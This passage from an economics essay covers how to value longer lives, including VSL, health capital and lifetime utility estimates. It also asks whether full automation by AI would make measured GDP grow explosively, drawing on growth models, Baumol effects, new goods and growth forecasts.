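The pill's effect on the growth record also depends on its launch price. Suppose it starts at five times the average income, so that only the richest 1 percent buy it, and its price then falls 100-fold as everyone else starts taking it. Spending on the pill stays at 5 percent of total spending, while the number of users grows 100-fold. By the spending-share rule, this multiplies chained GDP by 100 to the power 0.05, a rise of about 26 percent. If the pill had launched at the lower price, people would end up taking the same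 pill and living just as long, but GDP would not show this rise. If a single dose lasted for life, most of the sales would disappear from GDP once everyone had taken it, while people kept the extra years.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists put a money value on longer lives by looking at the choices people make about small risks. Suppose workers will take a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year only if it pays $500 a year more. Among 10,000 such workers, there will be one extra death a year on average, and together they will receive $5 million more in pay. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is therefore $5 million. This figure applies only to small risks, since few people would accept certain death for any sum.

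The example comes from *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006), which uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $6.3 million, the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure at the time. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 is $13.7 million.

These values are far higher than what most people earn in a lifetime, because people also value their free time and get more from what they buy than they pay for it. Murphy and Topel work this out for a 50-year-old man who earns $60,000 a year from 2,000 hours' work. His 2,000 hours of free time are worth another $60,000 at the same wage. They then add a consumer surplus of 2.11 times this $120,000, which brings the value of one year of his life to about $373,000.

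The surplus is the most uncertain part. It depends on how well people could make up for losing a year by spending more in their remaining years. If they could do this easily, they would lose little beyond that year's income and free time. The surplus also depends on how poor a person would have to be before life was no longer worth living. Different assumptions about these two things give the year a value from $169,000 to $731,000.

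### What the twentieth century's extra years were worth

American life expectancy at birth rose by about 30 years between 1900 and 2000. Murphy and Topel estimate that the gain was worth over $1.2 million to the average American alive in 2000.

Over the 20th century, the remaining life expectancy of a 30-year-old man rose from 34.9 to 46.2 years. Murphy and Topel value this gain at about $1 million. By their estimate, a man of 30 in 2000 would have valued his current life about as much as one with $1 million more but 11.3 fewer years. Readers can check this against their own preferences.

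Murphy and Topel estimate that the fall in death rates between 1970 and 2000 was worth $95 trillion to the population of 2000 and to future generations. That is about $3.2 trillion a year over the 30 years, or about half of GDP. Half of the gain came from progress against heart disease. The long-run cost of medical care, which GDP does record, rose by about $35 trillion over the same period, leaving a net gain of about $61 trillion.

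The balance was much worse for some groups. For women aged 85 and over, the extra spending came to nearly six times the value of the extra years, not counting any improvement in their quality of life. GDP included all of the spending, so an expensive treatment that does little good can raise GDP by more than a cheap one that saves many lives.

### Does counting health make growth faster?

Longer lives make people better off than GDP suggests, but counting them doesn't necessarily raise the growth rate. Murphy and Topel also value the extra years of life in the decade when Americans gained them, as if that decade had produced them. They call this health capital and add it to GDP in much the same way as newly built houses.

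| Yearly average per person, 2004 dollars | GDP | Health capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1910 | $6,011 | $4,987 | $10,998 |
| 1940–1950 | $13,592 | $12,314 | $25,906 |
| 1950–1960 | $15,856 | $4,951 | $20,807 |
| 1960–1970 | $20,343 | $2,381 | $22,724 |
| 1970–1980 | $25,342 | $12,839 | $38,181 |
| 1980–1990 | $28,381 | $7,305 | $35,685 |
| 1990–2000 | $32,057 | $8,240 | $40,297 |

GDP per person grew 5.3-fold between the first decade of the century and the last, while the total including health grew only 3.7-fold. Including health also makes the smooth growth record very uneven. From the 1950s to the 1960s, GDP per person rose 28 percent but the total rose only 9 percent. From the 1960s to the 1970s, a decade with a reputation for stagnation, the total rose 68 percent.

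William Nordhaus, who also estimated the price of light, seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Health of Nations*. He found that accounting for health would substantially increase the estimated improvement in American welfare over the twentieth century. HCPLive reports that he valued the century's gain in life expectancy at about as much as the consumption of all other goods and services combined. Murphy and Topel report that he also asked which people would rather keep, the progress in health since 1950 or the progress in everything else, and found the two about equally valuable.

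These results differ because they measure different things. A country that builds the same number of houses every year has no growth in construction, but its people are better housed each year. Similarly, steady medical progress can make people much better off even if its pace never increases. Nordhaus's measure is the one that matters for living standards. Taken at face value, it implies that living standards improved about twice as much as consumption figures suggest.

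Murphy and Topel's comparison also assumes that the value of a year of life rises in proportion to GDP per person. If people in 1900 valued extra years less relative to their incomes, as poor people often do, health capital was smaller in the early decades and the total grew faster than the table shows.

### A welfare measure that counts years

*Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) combines consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into a single number, expressed as an amount of consumption so that it can be compared with income. The number is how much consumption a person would need in one country to be as well off, on average, as a random person in another.

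A simplified calculation shows why longer lives are worth so much. Suppose that each year of life adds 5 points of well-being, and that points rise with the natural logarithm of consumption, so doubling consumption adds about 0.7 points a year. A person who lives 77 years instead of 70 gains 35 points. To gain the same 35 points over 70 years, a person would need an extra half a point a year, which requires 1.65 times as much consumption. A life that is 10 percent longer is therefore worth about as much as 65 percent more consumption.

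Such adjustments change comparisons between countries. In 2007, French GDP per person was 67 percent of the American figure and consumption per person was 60 percent, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being*. Jones and Klenow's measure puts Western Europe considerably closer to American living standards than GDP does. Poorer countries look further behind because people there die younger and incomes are less equal, according to Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare*.

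The measure also grew faster than income from the 1980s to the mid-2000s, at about 3 percent a year compared with 2 percent. At that rate, living standards double every 24 years instead of every 36.

Jones and Klenow's measure takes consumption figures as given, so it treats new goods the way those figures do and, like them, depends on the order of events. Trammell and Jones try to avoid consumption figures altogether.

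### Measuring lifetime utility without a price index

This approach uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) to infer how good life is. W is the wellbeing a person expects from the rest of life, with death counting as zero. Economists call this lifetime utility, and it includes wellbeing from any source, such as smartphones, clean air, political freedom or the company of friends.

1. An extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death costs the person W ÷ 10,000.
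2. Extra pay makes up for this risk when the pay, multiplied by the marginal utility of a dollar, equals W ÷ 10,000.
3. The VSL is 10,000 times that pay, so VSL = W ÷ marginal utility of a dollar.

If W is 100 points and an extra dollar is worth 0.00001 points, the VSL is $10 million, and the worker needs $1,000 to accept the risk. Nobody can observe the value of a dollar in points, but we can infer how fast that value changes from how much people choose to save.

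4. A dollar saved today becomes 1 + i dollars next year, where i is the interest rate. People who are content with their saving must value the two about equally, after allowing for ρ, the rate at which they discount future wellbeing. The marginal utility of a dollar must therefore fall by about i − ρ a year.
5. Since W = VSL × marginal utility of a dollar, the growth rate of W is the sum of the growth rates of the other two:

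growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + ρ − i

If the VSL grows 6 percent a year, the interest rate is 5 percent and the discount rate is 1 percent, lifetime utility grows 2 percent a year. These figures are not corrected for inflation. If inflation were 3 points higher and people expected it, VSL growth and the interest rate would both be 3 points higher, and the increases would cancel out. The method therefore avoids the problems of measuring real consumption, such as deciding what an iPhone would have been worth in 1940.

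The formula also assumes that savers can buy annuities, which pay a higher return because the seller keeps the money when the saver dies. Without annuities, the risk of dying before spending their savings makes people discount the future more, as if they were more impatient. Allowing for this would add about 1 percentage point a year to the growth of lifetime utility.

### Results for the United States since 1940

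Trammell and Jones find that American lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940. The usual method, which applies a fixed formula for wellbeing to real consumption, gives about a doubling.

That method gives small gains because its formula has steeply diminishing returns. Trammell measures wellbeing per year by dividing annual consumption by $1,000 and taking the logarithm, so life at $1,000 a year is worth no more than death. If consumption rises more than sixfold, from $8,000 to $50,000, wellbeing per year rises only 1.9-fold. A further ten years of 30 percent growth would multiply consumption by 14 and wellbeing by less than 1.7. On this view, even explosive growth would not be worth much. If new goods keep raising the limit on how good life can get, as in the Golden Horde example, a fixed formula misses the main source of progress.

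The VSL figures for 1940 to 1980 come from the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, who used the same method to estimate one for each decade from census data on men aged 18 to 30 with at least some high school education. Trammell and Jones extend the series with the Department of Transportation's figure for 2024. The results below come from their March 2026 slides, which they label preliminary. All figures are in percent a year and assume a discount rate of 1 percent.

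| Period | VSL growth | Interest rate | Lifetime utility growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

This series gives a nearly sevenfold rise over the whole period. A second series, which assumes that the VSL rose in proportion to income, gives a roughly fivefold rise.

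All of the gain in the table comes before 1980. Lifetime utility then falls half a percent a year, or about a fifth in total. That is hard to believe, because Americans gained years of life, the internet and many new medicines over the same period. The fall most likely comes from joining two different sources. Costa and Kahn's figures describe young men, while the government's figure does not distinguish people by age or sex. Trammell himself worries that "not much can be learned" from extending the series this way. The evidence for 1940 to 1980 is stronger because it all comes from one method, but it covers only young men.

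The war could have distorted the starting point if young men in 1940 expected to die in it and so placed a low value on safety. To check this, Trammell starts in 1950 instead and finds that lifetime utility still more than tripled by 1980.

### How much depends on the interest rate

Any error in the interest rate, the discount rate or VSL growth has a much larger effect on the answer after compounding over 84 years. Each extra percentage point on the interest rate divides the total gain by about 2.3. Trammell and Jones start from the interest rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. They add 1 point because investors accept a low return on something so safe and easy to sell. The slides show how the total changes with other choices, using the series in which the VSL follows income.

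| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 as a multiple of 1940 |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| 1 point higher (baseline) | 5.1 |
| 2 points higher | 2.2 |
| 3 points higher | 1.0 |
| 4 points higher | 0.4 |

With an interest rate 4 points above the Treasury bill rate, life in 2024 is worth less than half as much as in 1940. Many people plausibly face a rate that high. Someone with an 8 percent loan can earn 8 percent by repaying it faster, so the loan rate governs that person's saving. Trammell and Jones also say that estimates based on the high returns and risks of shares can make utility growth negative, and that they are still working on the problem.

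Few Americans would want to go back to the medicine and housing of 1940, so a result of 0.4 is a better reason to doubt the 4-point adjustment than to doubt progress. But anyone who rejects the result for this reason is using a prior belief about progress to choose the interest rate. The choice between a twofold and a twelvefold gain then also depends partly on prior beliefs, so we can't say the method measured the gain. According to Faster, Please!, Trammell and Jones call the calculation "just suggestive".

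In a more demanding test covering 1940 to 1980, Trammell assumes that savers could have earned 7 percent a year without risk, far more than Treasury bills paid. Lifetime utility still grows 61 percent, compared with 46 percent under the usual method with assumptions that favour fast growth. Removing the gap for those four decades would therefore take quite extreme interest rates.

### Other explanations for the rising value of life

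If Costa and Kahn's figures are right and the VSL did outpace interest rates, people may have become much better off, but Trammell lists other possible explanations.

People may have grown more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to how good their lives are. The formula measures how much better life is than death, so a person who stops believing in heaven, starts believing in hell, or wants to live longer for the sake of others will pay more to stay alive without enjoying life any more than before.

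Workers may also have changed their minds about how dangerous their jobs are. If miners in 1940 underestimated the risks of mining and miners in 1980 did not, the later miners would demand a larger premium for the same danger. Economists who divided that premium by the true risk would find a rising VSL, even if workers' willingness to pay for safety had not changed.

Or the VSL may have risen more slowly than Costa and Kahn estimate. Their figures imply that it grew faster than consumption. The economists Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy argue from other data that the VSL rises only 0.5 to 0.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in consumption. Trammell finds that using a slow-growing VSL narrows the gap between the two measures of utility but does not come close to closing it.

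The remaining possibility is that the value of an extra dollar fell faster than savers expected. Interest rates reflect those expectations, and savers in the mid-twentieth century may have been putting money aside for another Great Depression that never came. If so, the formula overstates the gain in utility.

Trammell takes the result as modest evidence for all of these explanations, including faster progress, because the gap is too large for any one of them to explain easily. The explanations would have different consequences for policy. If squeamishness about death or mistaken beliefs about risk explain much of the rise, governments have less reason to base safety rules on what people will pay to avoid risk.

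### What this means for AI that extends life

Murphy and Topel's estimates suggest how much medical breakthroughs from AI might be worth. Murphy and Topel estimate that a cure for cancer would be worth about $50 trillion to current and future Americans, and a 10 percent cut in deaths from all causes about $18.5 trillion, before subtracting the cost of achieving either. These figures are based on the population and incomes of 2000, so they would be larger today.

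Medical breakthroughs are worth more together than separately, because curing cancer does less for someone who would soon die of a heart attack. Murphy and Topel calculate that the fall in death rates between 1970 and 2000 raised the value of further progress by about 18 percent. An AI that cured many diseases in a few years would therefore be worth more than the sum of what each cure would be worth alone.

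GDP would capture little of the value of longer lives. It would reflect sales of the new medicines, lower spending on old treatments, and any extra work people did. If the medicines were cheap and most people still retired at 65, GDP per person could fall even as AI added 30 years to everyone's life. A forecast of ordinary GDP growth therefore doesn't rule out AI transforming medicine, and GDP could grow explosively without any progress on ageing.

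Lifetime utility as Trammell and Jones define it would include the added years, but their formula could still misjudge a sudden breakthrough. The formula uses the interest rate to infer how people expected the value of a dollar to change, and a surprise invention can change it in ways nobody expected. Suppose a pill raises lifetime utility by 80 percent, and people cut their spending to pay for a longer retirement, so an extra dollar becomes worth 30 percent more to them. The VSL then rises by only 38 percent (1.8 ÷ 1.3). Last year's interest rate was set before anyone knew of the pill, so the formula can't correct for this and gives a gain of about 38 percent instead of 80. If AI also made everyone suddenly richer, an extra dollar would be worth less and the error could go the other way.

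The VSL could even fall while life gets better. Trammell points out that new goods might raise the value of an extra dollar by more than they raise the value of life as a whole. If new goods from AI made life 10 percent better but made an extra dollar worth 30 percent more, the VSL would fall by about 15 percent. People would then accept more danger for the same pay, even though their lives had improved.

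## Why would full automation be expected to make measured GDP explode?

The case for explosive growth starts from full automation. Robots that build more robots would raise measured GDP because firms make and sell them, whereas a cheap medicine that adds decades to people's lives would barely raise it.

### Robots that build robots

Trammell sets out the argument with a model that economists call AK, after its formula for output. K is the number of robots, and A is the number of robots that one robot could build in a year if it built nothing else. Counted in robots, the economy's output is A × K. People save a share s of this output by building new robots, and consume the rest. If a share d of the robots wears out each year, then

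growth = s × A − d

Suppose there are 1,000 robots that could each build two more a year. People save 20 percent of output, and 10 percent of the robots wear out each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots at the start of the year | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,690 |
| Output, in robots' worth | 2,000 | 2,600 | 3,380 |
| New robots | 400 | 520 | 676 |
| Robots that wear out | 100 | 130 | 169 |
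| Goods consumed, in robots' worth | 1,600 | 2,080 | 2,704 |

Everything in the table grows 30 percent a year without any inventions, and inventions would raise that rate. If a robot could build three robots a year, growth would be 50 percent. If research raised A by 10 percent a year, growth would rise from 30 percent to 34 percent the next year and to about 94 percent after ten years.

Measured GDP would grow just as fast. New robots count as investment and other goods as consumption, and when every quantity grows 30 percent, the spending-share rule gives 30 percent growth regardless of the shares. This result requires homothetic tastes, or at least that people shift their spending only towards goods whose output robots can increase equally fast.

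Today's economies also save roughly a fifth of their output, but their machines need people to run them, and a second laptop does little for an office worker. Full automation removes this limit, but that alone would not make growth explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at about $70 trillion, and the economy produces a little under 40 cents of output a year for each dollar of it. If machines did all the work at that ratio, with 20 percent of output saved and 5 percent of capital wearing out each year, the economy would grow about 3 percent a year. Growth of 30 percent would need $1.75 of output a year from each dollar of capital, so a machine would have to produce output worth its own cost in about seven months. The argument for explosive growth therefore depends on how fast machines could pay for themselves.

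### How fast could machines pay for themselves?

In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu estimated that the economy could double in about a year. He inferred this from how quickly an AI chip could pay for itself. An H100, made by Nvidia, costs about $30,000 and, on one estimate, does about as many calculations per second as a human brain. If it ran software as capable as a person, it could earn $50,000 to $100,000 a year, like an American worker, and pay for itself in four to seven months.

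With these figures, A in the formula is between 1.7 and 3.3. If people saved 20 percent of output, growth would be 33 to 67 percent before wear. If chips last three years, wear subtracts 33 percentage points, leaving growth of zero to 33 percent. A yearly doubling therefore needs much higher saving. If people saved half of output, growth after wear would be 50 to 133 percent.

The $30,000 also leaves out a body for physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots costing about $100,000 each. If a chip and a body together cost $130,000 and earned the same wages, growth would be only 8 to 15 percent a year before subtracting wear, so explosive growth probably also requires much cheaper robots. Robots may get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience.

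Another weak point is the assumption that AI workers would keep earning today's wages as they multiply. A million extra accountants would push down the price of accounting, especially if they had no extra computers or clients. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) partly deal with this by letting investors build other capital alongside the AI workers, so that neither becomes scarce. They estimate that an AI able to replace one worker would cost about $15,000, and find that growth then exceeds 30 percent if people save at least 20 percent of output. By their formula, a tenfold fall in that cost would reduce the necessary saving to 4 percent. But if the brain does ten times as many calculations as they assume, which is within the range of estimates, even saving all output would barely be enough for 30 percent growth at current chip prices.

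This argument applies directly to measured GDP because it uses market prices. Customers' payments for the chip's work add to GDP, and the next chip counts as investment.

Trammell uses octopuses to show that the upper limit on A is very high. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so it is physically possible for an intelligent, dexterous machine to copy itself at least that fast. Robots might multiply even faster, since a specialised supply chain could build them, while each octopus egg has to build a whole octopus by itself. At 250,000-fold a year, an economy would grow tenfold in about ten weeks.

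Such growth could not last long. If all the descendants of a one-kilogram octopus survived and multiplied at this rate, they would outweigh the Earth within five years. Resources would also limit slower growth, but later. By Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates, people have built on only about 1.5 percent of the Earth's habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the planet carries roughly a thousand times the energy people use. Those limits leave room for output to grow about a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30 percent a year.

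### Compressing centuries into years

Trammell's other argument, which doesn't depend on counting robots, is that if machines could do everything people do, but 100 times as fast, they could produce the next 1,000 years of inventions, products and social changes in ten years.

Chained GDP depends on the order in which changes happen but not on how long they take, so its path dependence does not undermine this argument. If an economy goes through the same changes in the same order 100 times as fast, its chained GDP reaches the same level 100 times sooner, provided that statisticians also collect prices 100 times as often. Growth of 2 percent a year multiplies output 7.2-fold over a century, so fitting a century of growth into each year would mean annual growth of about 620 percent.

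*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the more moderate claim that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. It argues that total human research effort grows less than 5 percent a year, while AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Total research effort would therefore start to grow much faster once AI contributes as much as people do. If the century would otherwise have brought 2 percent economic growth a year, fitting that growth into exactly ten years means 22 percent a year. That meets Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, ten times the historical rate, but not the 30 percent test.

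Trammell sees weaknesses in the speed-up argument. Some technological development may have to happen in sequence, in which case more or faster workers wouldn't help much. A trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years, for example, may still take ten years. The machines might also invent different things than people would have, so the economy would follow a different path with its own growth rate. Even a perfect speed-up would give 100 times today's growth only if the present rate would otherwise have lasted for a millennium, which Trammell considers doubtful.

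### What standard growth models imply

*Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026) works out what happens if AGI counts as labour in a textbook model. The model starts with 100 million AI workers, all in the United States, and their number doubles every year. The starting number is about how many H100-equivalent chips the world is likely to have in 2030. Two thirds of income goes to labour, so a 1 percent rise in labour raises output by about two thirds of a percent.

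Doubling the labour supply every year, without extra capital, would raise GDP by 59 percent a year, since 2 to the power ⅔ is 1.59. Cunningham puts the increase at a third, which is about right for the early years, when the number of AI workers doubles but the number of human workers stays at 165 million. From the first to the second year after the AI workers arrive, total labour grows from 365 million to 565 million and output grows by 34 percent. As investment in buildings and machines catches up, GDP comes close to doubling every year.

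One objection is that new technology spreads slowly. Cunningham answers it by assuming that actual output closes only 3.5 percent of its gap with potential output each year, so half of any gap would remain after 20 years. The figures below assume that potential output starts at 1 and doubles every year.

| Year | Potential output | Actual output | Growth of actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.04 | 3.5 percent |
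| 2 | 4 | 1.14 | 10 percent |
| 3 | 8 | 1.38 | 21 percent |
| 4 | 16 | 1.89 | 37 percent |
| 5 | 32 | 2.94 | 56 percent |

Slow adoption delays explosive growth by only about three years here, because 3.5 percent of an enormous gap is still a large amount. But this assumes that the gap closes at the same percentage rate however large it gets. If firms could reorganise only a fixed number of workplaces each year, the delay would be much longer.

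Research could make growth accelerate further. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which allows for ideas becoming harder to find and implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. Doubling the number of robots, including robot researchers, would then double output directly and raise it another 25 percent through better technology, to about 2.5 times its original level. Each round of investment would therefore yield proportionally more than the one before.

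Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, disputes this in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). Hammond expects the gains from extra research to shrink towards zero without a major breakthrough, and calls AK models a "knife edge" because their growth lasts forever only if doubling the machines exactly doubles output. This is a good reason to doubt unlimited growth, but a weaker reason to doubt a decade of explosive growth. If each 1 percent increase in robots in the robot example raised output by only 0.9 percent, growth would start at 27 percent and still be about 20 percent after the number of robots had risen tenfold.

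In all these models, output behaves like a single good, so physical output and real GDP are the same. They imply that the economy could make far more things, but the effect on measured GDP also depends on what people spend their money on.

### Would the statistics miss the boom?

Erdil and Besiroglu consider the objection that AI could transform the economy without showing up in productivity statistics, because agencies might miss new products, better quality or a short burst of growth. They reply that GDP revisions in rich countries show no consistent tendency for first estimates to be too low. For the objection to hold, the errors would have to be so large and predictable that outsiders can foresee them, while competent agencies fail to fix them. Agencies would also have larger budgets and better technology in a booming economy.

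The evidence from revisions is limited because a revision compares an early estimate with a later one that mostly uses the same methods, so it can't reveal errors that both share, such as missing the benefits of new goods. But those errors have been about half a percentage point a year. They would have to become more than 50 times as large to make 30 percent growth look like 3 percent.

Another form of the objection is that free goods add little to GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free content would have raised US growth by 0.03 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2014, when growth averaged 2.5 percent. Free goods in that period were mostly media and software, so the estimate is weak evidence about a future in which free AI replaces lawyers and tutors whom people now pay.

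They conclude that measurement errors are unlikely to hide explosive growth. They add that a boom missing from the statistics would still matter, but it would not count as explosive growth by their definition.

### How much would slow sectors hold growth back?

A more serious objection, from the economist Tyler Cowen, is that the Baumol effect will shift spending to the slowest sectors and hold growth back. Patel put this argument to Erdil and Besiroglu, who agreed that the effect is real but said it does not by itself predict a growth rate. The rate depends on the size of the slow sector and on how easily people can replace its output with other goods.

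The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one good can replace another. At an elasticity of 0.7, people buy about 7 percent more robot-made goods relative to other goods when their relative price falls 10 percent. Relative spending on robot-made goods then falls, because the price falls by more than the quantity rises. With an elasticity of ⅓, it falls much faster.

Suppose that output of robot-made goods grows 40 percent a year and output of human services, such as childcare by people, grows 2 percent a year. The spending-share rule then gives these rates of real GDP growth:

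| Year | Services start at 10 percent of spending, elasticity 0.7 | Services start at 25 percent, elasticity 0.7 | Services start at 10 percent, elasticity ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 percent | 30.5 percent | 36.2 percent |
| 5 | 33.2 percent | 24.9 percent | 12.4 percent |
| 10 | 28.5 percent | 18.6 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 20 | 16.2 percent | 8.3 percent | 2.0 percent |

In the last column, people spend 98 percent of their money on human services after ten years, and the rapid increase in robot-made goods barely affects GDP growth. In the first column, growth stays close to 30 percent for a decade.

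Workers who lose their jobs to robots can also move into the slow sector. Suppose that a quarter of all tasks can be done only by people, that each task starts with the same number of workers, and that the elasticity is ⅓. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, if the number of people doing the human tasks stays the same, unlimited output from the other three quarters doubles GDP. If all the displaced workers move into the human tasks, four times as many people do them and GDP rises eightfold. That is growth of 23 percent a year over ten years, or 7 percent a year over 30. This boost happens only once, because eventually there are no more workers to move.

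Erdil and Besiroglu consider these assumptions pessimistic. They think that people would insist on human providers for only 5 to 10 percent of current tasks and that 0.7 is a more realistic elasticity. Those two values imply that GDP could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. But economists estimate elasticities from modest price changes, and nobody has observed how people spend when most goods are a thousand times as plentiful.

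Hammond points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet people in Washington pay baristas $17 an hour to do it. Cunningham replies that over the past 200 years people have mostly replaced local tailors and musicians with factory-made clothes and recordings. People may therefore want more human service as their incomes grow without ever devoting most of their spending to it.

A century of automation has left American growth at about 2 percent a year, which also seems to favour the sceptics. Clancy and Besiroglu discussed why in their 2023 debate. Clancy described a model in which machines take over 1 percent of research tasks each year, so people can put 1 percent more work into the remaining ones. If ideas also become 1 percent harder to find each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays steady. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each automated a small part of production,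 while AI could take over many tasks at once. Assuming AI can do most or all human tasks, Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent and Besiroglu put it at 65 percent.

Potlogea and Ho tested the Baumol effect with GATE, an Epoch AI model of how automation affects the economy, and found that the effect limited growth less than they had expected. In the model, growth can exceed 20 percent when AI can do 30 percent of tasks, but it can exceed 30 percent only when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of them. After they added obstacles, including uncertain investors and workers who can't change jobs, growth was still 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

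GATE also gives growth of 23 percent in 2027, which the paper considers extremely unlikely, and an ideal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025, when the largest announced plans were for about $500 billion. The paper cannot fully explain the gap. The model is therefore better evidence that ordinary Baumol effects need not prevent explosive growth than of when such growth might start.

### Would people want all that output?

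Growth would slow if robots produced more than people wanted, and Patel asked who would consume it all. Besiroglu replied that average income worldwide is about $10,000 a year, while some people spend millions and still seem to value spending more. Even without new kinds of goods, raising the average to $1 million would allow about 18 years of 30 percent growth. The true figure is probably lower, because some of what the rich buy, such as a house in the best neighbourhood, would stay scarce however many robots there were.

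Erdil and Besiroglu expect most of the growth to come from greater variety, as it did in the Industrial Revolution, when people mostly gained new kinds of transport, food and medicine rather than more of the old ones. This example shows that variety can keep people spending, but not that it can keep growth at 30 percent, since measured growth then was closer to 1 percent a year. For growth to stay explosive, the output of the new goods must also grow very fast, which Trammell doubts will always happen.

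Hammond doubts that demand would keep up with production. Rich people have no more hours in the day than anyone else, and the comedian Jay Leno can't drive all the cars he collects. Hammond also argues that if the owners of robots spent all their income on more robots, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, as with the empty cities that Chinese developers have built. GDP would count the robots as investment for a while, but their price would fall once people expected nobody to want what the robots made. Continued growth would therefore need another source of demand, which could be governments that want armies or people who want to settle space.

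### What forecasters predict

Most forecasters expect much less growth than these models imply, but they often forecast different quantities. The table gives forecasts from 2025 and 2026. The survey figures come from Karger and colleagues, who also report the estimates from the OECD and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, an economic forecasting group. The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026) reports Musk's figure. The Federal Reserve's median projection for the same year is 2.4 percent.

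| Forecast | Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | Level of US GDP in 2035, compared with no AI | 1.5 percent higher |
| OECD, 2025 | Yearly growth in output per hour over ten years, in highly exposed countries | 0.4 to 1.3 points higher |
| Musk, September 2026 | US GDP growth in 2027 | 4 percent |
| Moll and Imas, September 2026 | GDP growth in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years | 4 to 5 percent a year |
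| Economists in the survey, March 2026 | US GDP growth in 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5 percent a year |
| AI experts in the survey, March 2026 | US GDP growth in 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | 5.3 percent a year |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025 | Growth of the economy after full automation | Doubling about every year |

A forecast of the level of GDP can sound larger than it is because the gain is spread over many years. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* converts to 0.68 percentage points of growth a year. Penn Wharton's estimate of 1.5 percent comes to about 0.15 points a year.

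Other forecasts are about total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Daron Acemoglu's estimate with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, while Aghion and Bunel, using the same formula with different inputs, expect 0.5 to 1.3 points. Even if TFP grows slowly, GDP could still grow explosively. In the robot example, TFP (A) stays constant, yet GDP grows 30 percent a year because the robots multiply.

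Output per hour can also grow faster than GDP if people work less. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, which would reduce annual GDP growth by about half a percentage point.

The survey's rapid scenario also falls short of full automation, which explains some of the gap between the economists' 3.5 percent and the growth models' results. The economists also told Karger and colleagues that power plants and data centres take years to build, that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, and that no rich country has ever sustained double-digit growth. Their 80 percent range was 1 to 7 percent, and even the top of it is far below 30 percent.

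## How could everything be automated while measured growth stays ordinary?

Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that growth could be slow even if machines did everything. The technology that automates all existing work may also bring new goods. If people move most of their spending to new goods whose output grows slowly, measured growth will be slow too, however fast the output of everything else rises. Most people who expect slow growth after AGI instead point to work that machines can't do, or that customers want a person to do.

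### A second good arrives with the robots

Trammell's first example uses the two-good economy from the discussion of path dependence, in which wellbeing is log(x₁) + x₂. An extra unit of good 1 is therefore worth 1/x₁, while an extra unit of good 2 is always worth 1. Growth rates compound continuously, so a quantity growing at 30 percent rises 35 percent over a year, and one growing at 100 percent multiplies by 2.7.

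1. At first only good 1 exists. Its output grows 2 percent a year, and so does GDP.
2. In year 0, when each person has one unit of good 1, a new technology lets machines make everything that people would ever have made without it. It also makes good 2 possible. The two goods cost the same to make, so they sell at the same price. One more unit of either is worth 1, so people are just on the point of buying good 2.
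3. For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows 30 percent a year. A second unit of good 1 would be worth less than a unit of good 2, so all the extra capacity goes into good 2. Capacity rises about 67-fold (e to the power 0.3 × 14), which gives each person 1 unit of good 1 and 66 units of good 2. GDP grows 30 percent a year.
4. From year 14, productivity in good 1 grows 100 percent a year, while productivity in good 2 stops growing. Each time the quantity of good 1 doubles, its price halves, so it keeps 1/67 of total spending. GDP therefore grows 100 ÷ 67, or about 1.5 percent a year.

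If nobody had invented good 2, GDP would have grown 30 percent a year until year 14 and 100 percent a year from then on. Ten years later, the two economies look like this:

| Year 24 | Without good 2 | With good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units of good 1 per person | 1.5 million | 22,000 |
| Units of good 2 per person | 0 | 66 |
| GDP as a multiple of year 0 | 1.5 million | 77 |
| Wellbeing | 14.2 | 75.7 |

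GDP is about 19,000 times higher in the economy without good 2, but its people are worse off. They would need about 10³³ units of good 1 each to be as well off as people in the other economy.

Better price surveys would not close this gap, because Good 2 goes on sale at exactly its reservation price. Its launch therefore creates no consumer surplus for the price index to omit.

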